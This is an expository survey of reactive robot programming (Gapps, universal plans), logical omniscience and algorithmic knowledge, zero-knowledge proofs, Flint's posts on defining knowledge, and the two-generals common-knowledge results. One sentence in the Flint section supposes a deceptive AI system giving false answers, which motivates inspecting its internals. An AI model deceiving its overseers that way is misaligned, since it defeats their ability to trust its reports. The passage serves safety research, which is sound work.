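*Goals as Parallel Program Specifications* (Kaelbling, 1988) presented Gapps as an alternative to classical planning. A classical planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the robot's present situation to its goal. This search can take too long, requires every action's effects to be predictable, and seldom allows for a robot that moves and talks at the same time. Kaelbling believed that the vast majority of what any agent does is routine and needs no such search.

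A Gapps designer first lists the outputs that the robot can control separately, such as the speed of each wheel and a string of words to speak. Gapps has three basic kinds of goal: do(a) means performing the action a now, ach(p) means making p true as soon as possible, and maint(p) means keeping p true for as long as possible if it is already true. A reduction rule replaces a goal with a more specific one. For example, one rule reduces the goal of being at a place to turning towards it if the robot is facing the wrong way, and to moving towards it otherwise.

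The compiler turns each goal into a program, which is a set of pairs. Each pair consists of a condition that the circuit can test and an action to take when the condition is true. An action may leave some outputs blank, meaning that any value will do. Programs combine as follows:

- A "do" goal gives one pair, whose condition is always true. Its action sets one output and leaves the others blank.
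- "Or" puts the pairs from both programs into one set.
- "And" combines every pair from one program with every pair from the other. Two actions are compatible if, for each output, they agree or at least one of them is blank. The combined pair applies when both conditions are true and the actions are compatible.
- "If" adds its test to the conditions of one program and the opposite test to those of the other.
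- "Prio" sets an order of priority, so that the second program applies only when the first has no action to offer.

For an "ach" or "maint" goal, the compiler finds every matching rule, compiles the result of each and joins the compiled results with "or". The final circuit checks the conditions in a fixed order and outputs the action for the first true one, filling any blanks with arbitrary values. If no condition is true, it outputs an error signal.

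Kaelbling and Rosenschein showed that any action the compiled program supplies "leads to" the goal. For maint(p), this means that if p is true now, the action ensures that p is true at the next tick. For ach(p), it means only that p can still become true eventually. A robot that spins in place forever meets this condition, as long as it could still reach its destination. Kaelbling and Rosenschein wanted to require progress, but they found it hard to define in a way that suits every task.

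The compiled program can also have no action at all. Suppose a robot has to fetch a hammer and a saw from different rooms. The standard program for each tool sends the robot a different way, so combining the programs with "and" leaves no action compatible with both. The designer has to add a rule, such as fetching the nearer tool first and holding on to it while fetching the other.

Kaelbling also let designers replace the test for compatible actions. One suggestion was to average two velocities. The first points towards the destination, with a length proportional to the distance to it. The second points away from the nearest obstacle, with a length inversely proportional to the square of the distance to it. Suppose both constants of proportionality are 1, the destination is 10 metres ahead, and an obstacle is half a metre ahead. The velocities are 10 forwards and 4 backwards, so their average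 is 3 forwards, towards the obstacle. The robot slows down as it approaches and stalls about 32 centimetres from the obstacle, where the two velocities cancel out, which may be too close for some robots. Kaelbling noted that a safer version would average two velocities only if they lie in the same half-plane, which rules out this case.

### A block in the corner

Kaelbling gives the example of a robot that can talk and push blocks. It has three goals, listed here from most to least important:

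1. Never crash (a "maint" goal).
2. Get a certain block into room 3 (an "ach" goal).
3. Leave people undisturbed (a "maint" goal).

The designer joins the goals with "prio-and", which tries to satisfy them all together. If it cannot, it drops the last goal and tries again, until only the first remains. Kaelbling compared this structure to Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics.

The designer also supplies rules about which actions serve each goal. Any movement that keeps the robot from touching a wall satisfies the first goal. The robot can get the block to room 3 by pushing it or by asking a person to move it. Any action that leaves the speech output blank avoids bothering people. Pushing meets this condition because it sets the wheel speeds and leaves speech blank, but asking for help does not because it puts words in the speech output.

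| Goals still in force | Ways to satisfy them | Block in the open | Block in a corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Push silently | Pushes | No action available |
| No crash, block to room 3 | Push, or ask for help | Not needed | Asks for help |
| No crash | Any movement that avoids walls | Not needed | Not needed |

To get behind a block in a corner, the robot would have to occupy the same space as a wall, so pushing would violate the first goal. With the third goal dropped, the robot may speak, and it asks someone to move the block. Once the block is out of the corner, the first row of the table applies again and the robot goes back to pushing, without the designer having had to write a rule about corners.

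Because the action component has no memory, it produces the same request at every tick until the block moves. A designer who wants the robot to make the request only once must make the perception component record that the robot has made it.

### A plan for every situation

Marcel Schoppers introduced the term "universal plan" in 1987. *On the Size of Reactive Plans* (1996) explains that a classical planner produces a sequence of actions that leads to the goal, whereas a universal plan is a function from states to actions, so the robot chooses each step according to the current state. Kaelbling wrote in 1988 that Schoppers's plans were too large for practical use. In 1990, Kaelbling and Rosenschein pointed out that a compiled Gapps program can be seen as a universal plan.

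They gave an example with three blocks, a, b and c. The goal is to have a on b and b on c by time 2, which leaves time for two moves. A single general rule makes the compiler work backwards, first finding the arrangements from which one move reaches the goal, and then those from which one move reaches one of these. The result has five pairs:

| Time | Arrangement | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | b on c, with a and b clear | Put a on b |
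| 0 | b on c, with a and b clear | Put a on the table |
| 0 | a on b, b on c | Put a on the table |
| 0 | All three clear | Put b on c |
| 0 | b on a, with b and c clear | Put b on c |

The third pair undoes a finished tower. This is acceptable at time 0 because the robot still has time to put block a back, and it leaves the robot free to pursue another goal in the meantime. Three blocks can be arranged in 13 ways, and at time 0 the program has an action for only four of them. The other nine need three or four moves, so with a later deadline the program would have actions for them all.

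The number of arrangements grows quickly, however. Nine blocks have about 4.6 million. Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning* (1989), used nine blocks that have to spell "fruitcake" as an example of a problem too large for universal plans, and supported this with a general counting argument. With n independent on-off sensors there are 2^n situations. If the robot has a actions that it can take or not take, the number of possible plans is

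(2^a)^(2^n)

A gate with two inputs can be any of 16 types, and each connection can come from any gate or sensor. The number of different circuits with g gates is therefore at most

16^g × (g + n)^(2g + a)

There are enough circuits for all the plans only if g grows roughly as fast as 2^n. With one action, that means about 31,000 gates for 20 sensors and about 20 million for 30.

The Winter 1989 issue of *AI Magazine* printed Ginsberg's article with replies by Schoppers and David Chapman. Schoppers argued mainly that real planning problems have structure. This is a serious reply, because Ginsberg's count covers all functions from situations to actions, and most of these are arbitrary tables nobody would want a robot to follow. Chapman's *Penguins Can Make Cake* (1989) described a program, Blockhead, that solves the fruitcake problem efficiently. Ginsberg had conceded that well-chosen sensors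 could make a plan small, but doubted that this would work in general. For example, if a small child keeps moving the blocks, the best response may be to carry two at once or to shut the child in another room, and the choice depends on many details.

Ginsberg also recognised that Rosenschein and Kaelbling had a way around the argument. Their perception component can do the planning and pass on a signal that amounts to "take action 1 now". The work still has to be done, but the count assumes a circuit without memory. The perception component has memory, so it can spread a long calculation over many ticks and reuse the same gates on each one.

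For problems too large to solve at compile time, Kaelbling and Rosenschein described a planner that does one step of its search at each tick and outputs "no answer yet" until it finishes. Gapps treats the planner's result as a perceived fact about the world, namely that a certain sequence of actions would achieve the goal. A robot that has to reach a room by a given time takes the first step of the plan if it has one, heads in the room's general direction if it has no plan but time is short, and otherwise waits. The planner must keep checking the conditions on which its plan depends and start again if one changes. In the worst case it never finishes, and the robot has only its reflexes. This comes close to what Ginsberg wanted, since he did not object to preparing in advance for all reasonably likely situations.

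Gapps programs can still become very large. "And" combines each pair for one goal with each pair for every other goal, so five goals with ten pairs each can produce 100,000 combinations.

Wooldridge and Jennings, in *Rosenschein and Kaelbling*, worried more broadly that the limits of the approach were unknown. They compared it to automatically synthesizing programs from specifications in temporal logic (the logic of statements about time), itself a difficult area of research. Gapps has an easier task because a person supplies the reduction rules. But when a compiled program has no action for some situation, we can't tell from that alone whether the goal was impossible there or the programmer left out a rule, as with the hammer and saw.

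### Use on real robots

Kaelbling reported that Gapps was very useful for programming the navigation of SRI's mobile robot, partly because programmers could write and test each behaviour separately. *Integrating Reaction Plans and Layered Competences Through Synchronous Control* (Bonasso, 1991) describes the use of an extended version of Gapps and Rex, the circuit language beneath it, on two land robots and an undersea robot. The robots performed their tasks robustly during normal changes in their surroundings, though the experiments were still in progress.

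Gat describes how three groups independently built robots with a fast control layer, a slow planner and, between them, a "sequencer" that switched behaviours on and off. Bonasso's group first used Gapps and Rex for its sequencer, but later replaced them with RAPs, James Firby's system, which selects from a library of stored procedures while the robot runs. Gat objected to using universal plans as sequencers because a robot often cannot tell what state it is in, and because such a plan ignores what has happened so far. Both objections are weaker against Gapps, whose conditions test what the perception component knows, which can include a record of the past.

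By the mid-1990s, Bonasso, Firby and colleagues considered it impractical to compile plans for every situation, and their design in *Experiences with an Architecture for Intelligent, Reactive Agents* included a planner that worked at run time. Some of their robots did well without the planner. One of them, Chip, used only the architecture's two lower layers, yet it picked up hundreds of pieces of trash over many trials and ran for several hours without difficulty. This fits Kaelbling's view that most activity is routine, although Chip's sequencer was RAPs and not a compiled circuit.

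### Whether such a robot uses symbols

Around the same time, Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, argued against Brooks's view that most intelligent behaviour needs no symbolic representation. Kirsh observed that the wires in Brooks's robots carry signals that correlate with conditions in the world, and that if such a correlation is enough for representation, these robots have it too. In situated-automata theory it is enough, provided the correlation is perfect. Kirsh, however, was interested in symbols in the narrower sense of parts that a machine can combine into larger expressions. A Gapps compiler manipulates such expressions, but the circuit it produces does not.

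Kirsh listed activities that seem to require symbols in the narrow sense, such as predicting what other agents will do, following a new recipe and taking advice. A compiled robot can obey a few types of command that its designer anticipated, but to learn new reduction rules while running, it needs machinery that stores and interprets them. Kaelbling and Rosenschein described such an interpreter and largely agree with Kirsh on this point.

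Kirsh's remarks on desire pose a harder problem for Gapps. Someone choosing a meal balances taste, cost, health and comfort, and Kirsh argued that a strict ranking cannot capture this. "Prio-and" is a strict ranking, so unless the designer adds conditions to the rules, the block-pushing robot will bother people whenever it cannot push the block, however busy they are and however little the block matters.

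Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, criticized a wider range of researchers: Lucy Suchman, Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, Jean Lave, James Greeno, Brooks, and Philip Agre and Chapman. They define a symbol as any pattern that stands for something and that a system can tell apart from other patterns. By this definition, Brooks's robots and Gapps circuits are symbol systems. To show that symbols and quick reactions are compatible, they described a program for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. At each step the program finds the largest disk not yet on the target peg and moves it, or starts moving whatever is in the way. It keeps no list of pending goals, and it can carry on if someone rearranges the disks. Kirsh would call many of the signals in such systems non-symbolic, so part of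 this dispute is about how to define "symbol".

Kaelbling (1993), in *Representation and Learning in Situated Agents*, treated the choice of representation as a technical one. Situated-automata theory lets designers compare different ways of storing the same information. Kaelbling concluded that symbolic representations are often inefficient and hard to keep correct, but preferable in some cases.

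In a constructed example, a robot works in a building with 1,000 people and 100 rooms, and it never knows where more than five people are at once. A fixed register for each person needs eight bits, seven for the room and one to show whether the entry is valid, so 1,000 registers need 8,000 bits. A list of five entries such as "person 412, room 37" needs 18 bits per entry, or 90 bits in all. The entries are symbols in Kirsh's sense, because any person can be paired with any room, and they can still be veridical. But the robot has to search the list to find a person, so a fixed register is better for something it needs at every tick, such as the distance to the nearest wall.

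## A machine that has seen the product of two primes

A robot that stores a list of people and rooms has to search the list before it can use an entry, but the search is short. The definition of knowledge ignores how long such a search takes, so a machine can count as knowing a fact that nobody could extract from its state in a lifetime. For example, a machine that has seen a number N, the product of two large primes, counts as knowing the primes even though it has no practical way to find them.

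### From 15 to a number with 617 digits

In a constructed example, a display shows 15, 21 or 35 and never changes during a run. A machine's local state is the number on the display. When that number is 15, the machine is in a local state that occurs only at points where the smaller prime factor of the displayed number is 3. The machine therefore knows that the smaller factor is 3, although it does no arithmetic.

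Another machine that reads only the last digit of the product would be in the same state for 15 and 35, so it would know that 5 is a factor but not whether the other factor is 3 or 7. More calculation could not settle this, because the machine lacks the necessary information.

The display could instead show N, a 617-digit product of two primes, p and q, with about 309 digits each. Encryption systems rely on the difficulty of factoring numbers of this size. But every number has only one prime factorization, so p and q are the factors in every situation where the display shows N. By the definition, the machine knows them just as it knew the factors of 15.

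The machine counts as knowing the factors because the definition requires only that a fact be true "at every point of the system where i has the same local state", whether or not the machine can work it out. Seel (1991), in *The Logical Omniscience of Reactive Systems*, traces the problem to two features of the resulting logic: agents know every logical truth, and they know everything that follows from what they know. Logicians call this logical omniscience. Arithmetic is the same at all points, so the machine knows that N = p × q even before the display lights up. Seeing the display adds the knowledge that the number shown is N. Since the machine knows the consequences of what it knows, it also knows that the number shown has the factors p and q.

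### The designers' reply

Halpern, Moses and Vardi, in *Algorithmic Knowledge*, give the usual reply, that K is external and the machine need not derive anything, and point to the many distributed systems that the definition has helped to analyse. The definition is also useful here. Since the machine knows the factors, a designer can conclude that a better sensor would not help and that only calculation is missing. For 15, 21 and 35, the designer can do the calculation in advance and build in a table with three rows. A table for all 617-digit products would need far more rows than there are atoms in the observable universe, an extreme case of the fast but unbuildable circuits that Rosenschein warned about.

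Seel worked out the reply for reactive systems, machines that respond quickly to their surroundings without reasoning over stored formulas. In Seel's model, the agent and the objects around it are automata with public and private states. An observer sees only the public states but knows some rules about how everything behaves. The observer starts with all the histories that fit the initial situation and eliminates those that conflict with later events or with the rules. The observer can then say that the agent knows whatever is true in all the remaining histories.

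The observer's logic includes logical omniscience, but this places no demands on the agent, which Seel says "satisfies the logic, but doesn't use it". The observer carries out any long chains of inference. The logic also has names only for events that matter to the agent's interaction with its surroundings, so number theory doesn't normally come up.

It does come up if a door opens only when the machine types the smaller factor of N within a minute. The correct number to type is then the same in all the remaining histories, but the machine still fails. Seel explains an agent's errors as wrong guesses, made when the correct action differs between histories, which isn't the case here. The reply therefore works for machines whose designers have already turned the relevant knowledge into behaviour, but it can't explain a failure caused by too little calculation.

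Seel expected readers to object that the problem was really about people and that reactive systems were too simple a case. Seel partly agreed, and thought that a theory of how human communities create mathematics would help more than another logic. But the machine at the door, which is not a person, also has the problem. Halpern, Moses and Vardi accept that an agent must be able to compute its knowledge to act on it.

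### Knowledge as what an agent can feasibly work out

Cryptographers needed a notion of knowledge that accounts for computation. In a zero-knowledge proof, a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true without giving the verifier any other knowledge. Wang (2020), in *Zero-Knowledge and An Epistemic Characterization of it*, gives a simple example of a proof that is not zero-knowledge. Someone can prove that 26,781 is not prime by pointing out that it equals 113 × 237, but the verifier then learns the factors as well. K cannot represent this gain in knowledge, because by its definition the verifier already knew the factors.

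A system usually keeps a fact from an observer by ensuring that the observer's state is compatible with many possibilities (*Knowledge and Security*, 2013). The product of two primes has only one factorization, so zero-knowledge proofs need a different basis for secrecy.

Wang describes a proof about graphs, which are sets of dots joined by lines. Two graphs, G₀ and G₁, are isomorphic if relabelling the dots of one produces the other. The prover has a relabelling f that turns G₀ into G₁ and wants to show that the graphs are isomorphic without revealing f. Each round has four steps:

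1. The prover applies a random relabelling h to G₁ and sends the result, H.
2. The verifier picks G₀ or G₁ at random and asks how to turn it into H.
3. If the verifier picked G₁, the prover sends h. If the verifier picked G₀, the prover sends the single relabelling that has the effect of f followed by h.
4. The verifier checks that the relabelling works.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, H can match at most one of them, so a cheating prover passes each round with probability at most 1/2. The chance of passing all 20 rounds is less than one in a million.

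The verifier gains nothing else because it could have produced the same conversation alone. It guesses which graph the question will be about, relabels that graph at random to get H, and then generates the question. If the guess was wrong, it discards the attempt and starts again, so each round takes two attempts on average. The conversations it keeps are distributed exactly like real ones. Cryptographers call a program that does this a simulator. A cheating prover can't use the same trick in a real conversation because it can't change H after hearing the question.

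Halpern, Moses and Tuttle (1988), in *A Knowledge-Based Analysis of Zero Knowledge (Preliminary Report)*, analysed such proofs using what they called practical knowledge, a notion based on Moses's work on agents with limited resources. *Modeling Adversaries in a Logic for Security Protocol Analysis* describes the central idea as limiting an agent's knowledge to what some algorithm in a given class could compute. The class might be the polynomial-time algorithms, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

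The 1988 analysis left one question open, which was whether a formula about knowledge could hold for exactly those proofs that are zero knowledge. Halpern, Pass and Raman (2009), in *An epistemic characterization of zero knowledge*, found such a formula. They identified knowing a fact about the initial state with being able to generate a witness for it, meaning a value that proves the fact. A witness for "N is not prime" could be one of its prime factors. Let R be any relation between initial states and witnesses that a polynomial-time algorithm can check, and let G(R, m, λ) mean that the verifier knows it can generate a witness for R at time m with probability at least λ. In simplified form, their condition is that whenever the prover really has a proof, the following holds at time 0:

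G(R, m, λ) → G(R, 0, λ − ε)

Here ε is negligible, meaning that as inputs get longer it eventually becomes smaller than 1 divided by any fixed power of their length. Whatever the verifier can generate during the conversation, it could have generated at the start with almost the same probability, perhaps by a different method. The proof is zero knowledge exactly when this holds for every such R and every polynomial-time verifier. The argument that zero knowledge implies this condition is short. A verifier with a method that works on the finished conversation can run the simulator at the start and apply the method to the simulated conversation. A prover who sends the factors of N violates the condition, since the verifier can then generate a factor with certainty but had almost no chance of doing so before.

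This account still uses K. "The verifier knows it can generate a witness" refers to all the points where the verifier has the same local state, but the fact known is now about the verifier's own abilities.

The drawback is that the definition is no longer useful for a single number. For any particular N, there is a very fast program that prints p and q, because somebody could have written the two primes into it. Whether a fast algorithm exists is an informative question only if the same algorithm has to work for an infinite family of numbers. Halpern, Moses and Vardi raise a related difficulty about yes-or-no questions. One program always outputs "Yes" and another always outputs "No", so one of them is right, but an agent that can run both does not have the answer unless it knows which to use.

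Whether the machine knows the factors also depends on the class of algorithms. If the class includes quantum algorithms, it does, because a quantum algorithm can factor in polynomial time. But polynomial time can still be far too long in practice. *A precise computational approach to knowledge* (Pass 2006) proposed a stronger notion that bounds more precisely what a participant gains from a conversation.

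### Knowledge as a procedure's answer

Halpern, Moses and Vardi's own repair makes the procedure part of the machine. An agent's local state becomes a pair (A, ℓ), where A is the algorithm that the agent currently uses to answer questions about its knowledge, and ℓ is the rest of its state. Given a formula and ℓ, A outputs "Yes", "No" or "?". "No" means that the agent does not know the formula to be true, and "?" means that the agent cannot work out whether it knows. Algorithmic knowledge, written X, then has a very short definition:

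Xᵢ p is true at (r, m) if A(p, ℓ) = "Yes", where (A, ℓ) is agent i's local state at (r, m).

Suppose the machine can divide the number on the display by any number in a question and can search for factors up to 1,000.

| Question | Display shows 15 | Display shows the 617-digit N |
|---|---|---|
| Does the machine know the factors in the sense of K? | Yes | Yes |
| A's output for "p is a factor", where p is the correct smaller factor | "Yes" | "Yes" |
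| A's output for "the second-last binary digit of the smaller factor is 1" | "Yes" | "?" |

The middle row shows why algorithmic knowledge must be defined carefully. If someone supplies the correct p, a single division confirms it. The machine therefore has algorithmic knowledge that p is a factor of N, even though it could never have found p itself. The question about a binary digit, by contrast, doesn't reveal any of the factor. The answers to about 1,024 such questions would give the whole factor, so a fast procedure that could answer them all could also factor N. The 2009 definition avoids the problem of a supplied p by requiring the verifier to generate the witness.

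Algorithmic knowledge need not be true, because A can output "Yes" for something false. X then describes a mistaken belief. To guarantee truth, the designer has to show that A is sound, meaning that it outputs "Yes" only if K p is true and "No" only if K p is false. An algorithm that always outputs "?" is sound but useless. If A is also complete, meaning that it never outputs "?", X is the same as K and the agent is again logically omniscient. Halpern, Moses and Vardi therefore suggest requiring completeness only for the questions that a program actually tests, in the states where it tests them. Rosenschein's tracking circuits come close to this arrangement, since a veridical location corresponds to a sound algorithm and a valid bit of 0 corresponds to "?".

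*Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge* notes that X has no nontrivial logical properties unless the designer restricts the algorithms. A machine can output "Yes" for p and for "if p then q", but "?" for q. It can even recognise that 15 = 3 × 5 but not that 15 = 5 × 3, because its algorithm A works on the wording of the formula. K is still better for impossibility proofs, while X is better for checking whether a particular machine can do a task.

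In exchange, X can describe learning by calculation. A must finish within one step of a run, so a longer calculation must extend over many steps, with intermediate results stored in ℓ. A machine can therefore gain algorithmic knowledge of a factor with its sensors switched off. X also fits the way engineers talk about acknowledgements. A message from a third computer may already imply that a packet has arrived, but a typical sender keeps resending until the acknowledgement comes, because its program checks only for the acknowledgement.

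The analyst still has to decide what belongs to the algorithm A and what belongs to the data ℓ. A decryption key, such as the factors of N, could count as either, and Halpern, Moses and Vardi let the choice depend on the application.

Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, compare algorithmic knowledge with three other approaches, including one that uses "impossible possible worlds". This approach changes the set of points in the clause that caused the problem. If the analyst adds points where the display shows N but N has different factors, the machine no longer knows the real factors. However, the list of runs then includes histories that could never happen. Seel raised a similar worry about the incoherent situations in Hector Levesque's logic of belief, asking what they could correspond to in the actual world.

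### A recorder that seems to know very little

Flint (2021) makes the opposite complaint. *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* introduces a series of posts on LessWrong, an online forum, about what it means for knowledge to accumulate in part of a physical system. Flint wanted a definition in terms of physics that did not assume which parts of the system were agents or computers. The motive was AI safety. If a robot vacuum had built up a sophisticated model of human psychology, Flint wanted to be able to detect this by examining its internals, since a deceptive system might give false answers. Flint considered four definitions and rejected them all.

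K depends only on correlation, so it can apply to a map in computer memory even though the map looks nothing like a coastline. Such a map is a problem for the proposal that knowledge accumulates when a region comes to resemble its surroundings, as a paper map does.

Another candidate, mutual information, also measures correlation:

I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y)

H is entropy, roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify a state. If an object is equally likely to be in any of eight places and a camera's memory always records which one, the memory and the object's location share three bits. Unlike K, mutual information comes in degrees. If a path is clear half the time and a sensor is right 90 percent of the time about whether it is clear, the sensor carries about 0.53 bits about the path, but neither reading gives it K-knowledge.

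Flint's counterexample is a rock orbiting the Earth. Light reflected from the Earth leaves subatomic traces on the rock's surface, so the rock shares an enormous amount of information with human affairs.

Flint tried to exclude the rock by counting only information in a "digital abstraction layer", a grouping of physical states whose changes are predictable without the finer details. The bits in a computer form such a layer, unlike the traces on the rock. But by this measure, a computer that only records everything it observes accumulates more knowledge than a person who forgets the observations and keeps a useful model of them.

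N determines its factors, so the factoring machine shares as much information with them before a year of calculation as it does afterwards. Likewise, turning the recorder's data into a model adds no mutual information and may lose some. K does not reflect this work either, so a recorder whose data determine the answer to a question knows that answer in K's sense.

The fourth candidate is based on action. *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* proposes suddenly moving an agent into a different environment and comparing its performance with what it would have achieved had it started there. The further it falls short, the more knowledge it had accumulated about the old environment. A go-kart that has planned for a right turn does badly if the turn suddenly becomes a left one. A kart that drives straight until it hits a wall does equally well either way, even if it carries a recorder.

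This test also distinguishes between two machines at the door, one that has spent a month finding the factors of a somewhat smaller number and one that has only stored the number. If the display changes at the last moment, the first machine fails, though it would have succeeded with another month's work. The second would have failed anyway, so its performance does not drop. In Flint's counterexample, a ship's crew maps a coastline, and then the ship sinks with the map aboard. Nobody ever acts on the map, so by this test there is no knowledge, although anyone who had boarded the ship would have seen an accurate map.

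Some readers rejected the counterexamples. A commenter called duck_master accepted that the rock knows about human affairs if one considers its quantum state, but said it knows much less as an ordinary macroscopic object. In terms of K, these descriptions correspond to different choices of local state. Duck_master then defined actionable knowledge as a representation simple enough for an agent to act on, and contrasted it with a computer that stores only cryptographic hashes of its observations, which are scrambled values that are infeasible to reverse. Flint replied that simplicity is not enough, because notches in wood that record the moon's path are simpler than a textbook on Newtonian mechanics but far less useful.

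Another commenter, Chloe Thompson, suggested measuring how much a record shortens the shortest program that outputs a given fact. Thompson soon withdrew the idea after noticing that it measures the length of programs, not their running time. By that measure, N contains almost all the information about its factors, because a short program can find them if it has unlimited time. Chris_Leong doubted that any definition of knowledge could be independent of goals.

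A reader of the go-kart post pointed out that the argument about the ship's map also applies to the recorder, since someone could retrieve the recordings and see that they are accurate. The reader suggested that the map and the recorder differ in how much computation it takes to get from the record to a decision.

Algorithmic knowledge captures much of that difference. If the recorder's procedure outputs "?" for "does the track turn right?", the recorder does not know the answer. The ship's navigator can answer questions from the map, so the navigator has algorithmic knowledge of the coastline whether or not the ship later sinks. But to apply X, someone must identify the procedure A inside the system and decide how to put questions to it. The designer of a protocol can do this, but Flint wanted a definition that would work on systems produced by machine learning, where nobody has labelled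 the parts.

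## Two generals who cannot be sure a message arrived

Machines that work together often need to know what the others know, as well as facts about their surroundings. Jim Gray, a database researcher, gave the best-known example in 1978. Two divisions of an army are camped on hilltops on either side of an enemy in the valley. They win if both attack at the same moment, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals have not agreed on a plan in advance, and neither will attack without being sure that the other will too. They can communicate only by a messenger, who normally needs an hour to cross but may get lost or be captured. Halpern and Moses show that the generals can never coordinate an attack, even on a night when the messenger gets through every time.

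### The first three messages

Let p be the fact that General A has proposed an attack at dawn. A sends the proposal, B acknowledges it, and A acknowledges the acknowledgement.

| Message that arrives | Now true | Still false |
|---|---|---|
| A to B: "Attack at dawn" | K_B p | K_A K_B p |
| B to A: "I got your proposal" | K_A K_B p | K_B K_A K_B p |
| A to B: "I got your reply" | K_B K_A K_B p | K_A K_B K_A K_B p |

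After the first message arrives, B knows about the proposal, but A does not know whether B received it. A will not attack without knowing this, and B knows that, so B replies. When the reply arrives, A knows that B knows. But B cannot tell whether the reply arrived, and if it did not, A will not attack. A can confirm the reply with a third message, but then A cannot tell whether that message arrived. Each message that arrives adds one level of knowledge, but its sender cannot tell whether it arrived.

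To describe the group as a whole, Halpern and Moses write E p for "everyone knows p":

E p = K_A p ∧ K_B p

E² p means E(E p), that everyone knows that everyone knows p, and so on. A knew p from the start, so E p holds once the first message arrives, E² p after the second and E³ p after the third. Common knowledge is all the levels together:

C p = E p ∧ E² p ∧ E³ p ∧ …

There is also a finite way to write this:

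C p ≡ E(p ∧ C p)

Something is common knowledge if everyone knows both the fact and that it is common knowledge. This definition refers to itself, so we can treat it as an equation, X ≡ E(p ∧ X), and look for statements X that satisfy it. A statement that is always false is one solution, since nobody can know a falsehood. Common knowledge is the weakest solution, true wherever any other solution is true, and logicians call it the greatest fixed point. Halpern and Moses think this form is closer to how common knowledge arises in practice. People who hear a public announcement enter a single state in which everyone knows the fact and knows that everyone is in that state, without working through infinitely many facts one by one.

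The fixed-point form also gives a short way to prove that something is common knowledge. If everyone knows a fact q wherever q is true, then q is common knowledge wherever it is true. This is called the induction rule.

### Attacking together requires common knowledge

Suppose the generals had a correct protocol, and let q be the fact that both are attacking. Take any point where q is true.

1. A is attacking. A's program is deterministic, so A also attacks at every other point where A has the same local state.
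2. The protocol is correct, so B attacks at all those points too. Hence q is true at all of them, which means that A knows q.
3. The same argument with the names exchanged shows that B knows q.
4. So everyone knows q wherever q is true, and by the induction rule q is common knowledge.

This holds even if the generals do not reason about each other. Two clockwork armies that always attacked together would have common knowledge of the attack in the same external sense that a thermometer knows the temperature.

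### No number of messages is enough

Halpern and Moses then prove that messages cannot create common knowledge if delivery is not guaranteed. If some messages have arrived by time t in one run, and none have in another run with the same starting states and clock readings, exactly the same facts are common knowledge at time t in both. They show this by removing the messages one at a time.

1. If a general has the same history at two points, a fact is common knowledge at both or at neither. When it is common knowledge, that general knows that it is, and what the general knows depends only on the general's history.
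2. Take a run in which k + 1 messages arrive before time t, and suppose that the last one goes to B. A hears nothing after that. There is therefore another possible run in which B does not get the message and A's history up to time t is unchanged.
3. By the first step, the same facts are common knowledge at time t in both runs, and at most k messages arrive in the new one.
4. Repeating this leads to a run in which no messages arrive.

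The generals start with no plan, so without messages they do not attack, and "both are attacking" is not common knowledge. By the theorem, it never becomes common knowledge, however many messengers get through. So in any correct protocol, nobody ever attacks.

Halpern and Moses define "not guaranteed" by two conditions. First, at any moment it is possible that no more messages will arrive. Second, an agent who receives nothing for a while cannot rule out that nobody else has received anything in that time. The proof uses only the second condition, which supplies the alternative run in step 2. The same result therefore holds when every message is certain to arrive but there is no limit on how long it may take.

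The theorem assumes only two things about knowledge, that what an agent knows is true and that it depends only on the agent's history. The theorem therefore still holds if the generals have less computing power, or if they count as knowing only what is written in their notebooks. It does not rule out common knowledge that needs no messages. If both generals can see the same clock, at 5 o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is 5 o'clock.

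Even if the generals don't have to attack at the same time, no protocol that ever leads to an attack can guarantee that if one general attacks, the other eventually will too. But if messages get through with a known probability, a protocol can make it very likely that both attack.

### Messages that always arrive

Common knowledge can be impossible to achieve even when delivery is certain and fast. In another of Halpern and Moses's examples, robot R2 sends robot D2 a message that arrives either at once or after exactly ε seconds. Both robots know this, but the message has no timestamp.

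Suppose R2 sends the message at time t. R2 can be sure that D2 has it only at t + ε. D2 cannot rule out that the message arrived instantly, so it has to wait ε seconds after receiving it before it knows that R2 knows the message arrived. Since D2 may have received the message as late as t + ε, R2 cannot be sure until t + 2ε that D2 has finished waiting. Each further level of "R2 knows that D2 knows" takes another ε seconds. If ε is a millisecond, the robots reach a thousand levels in one second, but they never reach all of them.

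Uncertainty about how long the message takes, rather than the delay itself, prevents common knowledge. If the message always took exactly ε seconds, it would be common knowledge at t + ε that R2 had sent it. This would also be true if the robots shared a clock and R2 wrote the sending time on the message.

The general theorem covers any system in which one agent's whole history could have happened very slightly later without any difference to the others. Halpern and Moses show that a little uncertainty about when machines start up and how long messages take is enough to meet this condition. If the possible shift is one millisecond, B cannot tell the present point apart from one where A is running a millisecond late. At that second point, A cannot tell it apart from the original run one millisecond ago. Two steps therefore lead one millisecond into the past, and 7.2 million steps lead back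 an hour. A fact is common knowledge only if it is true at every point that such steps can reach, and they reach back to the start of the run. Agents in such a system can therefore neither gain nor lose common knowledge.

### How anyone coordinates at all

Taken literally, this applies to people too. *Common Knowledge, Regained* points out that two people who look each other in the eye and shake hands on a deal do not have common knowledge of it, because the time their brains take to register the handshake varies slightly. Yet people make agreements all the time, and databases in different cities record the same transactions.

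Halpern and Moses's main answer is that common knowledge corresponds to perfectly simultaneous action, which hardly any task requires. They define weaker states of knowledge by replacing E in the fixed-point equation. For example, let E^ε p mean that, within some ε-second interval containing the present, each agent knows p at some moment. Then ε-common knowledge of p is the greatest fixed point of X ≡ E^ε(p ∧ X).

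| State of knowledge | When each agent knows | Communication that can provide it | Coordination it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common knowledge | All at the same moment | Exactly known delay, or a shared clock and a limit on delay | Simultaneous action |
| ε-common knowledge | Within the same interval of ε seconds | A broadcast that reaches everyone within ε seconds of each other | Actions at most ε seconds apart |
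| Timestamped common knowledge | When its own clock reads T | Known limits on delay and on differences between clocks | Actions at the same clock reading |
| Eventual common knowledge | At some time in the run | A broadcast that always arrives, with no limit on delay | Actions that everyone takes sooner or later |

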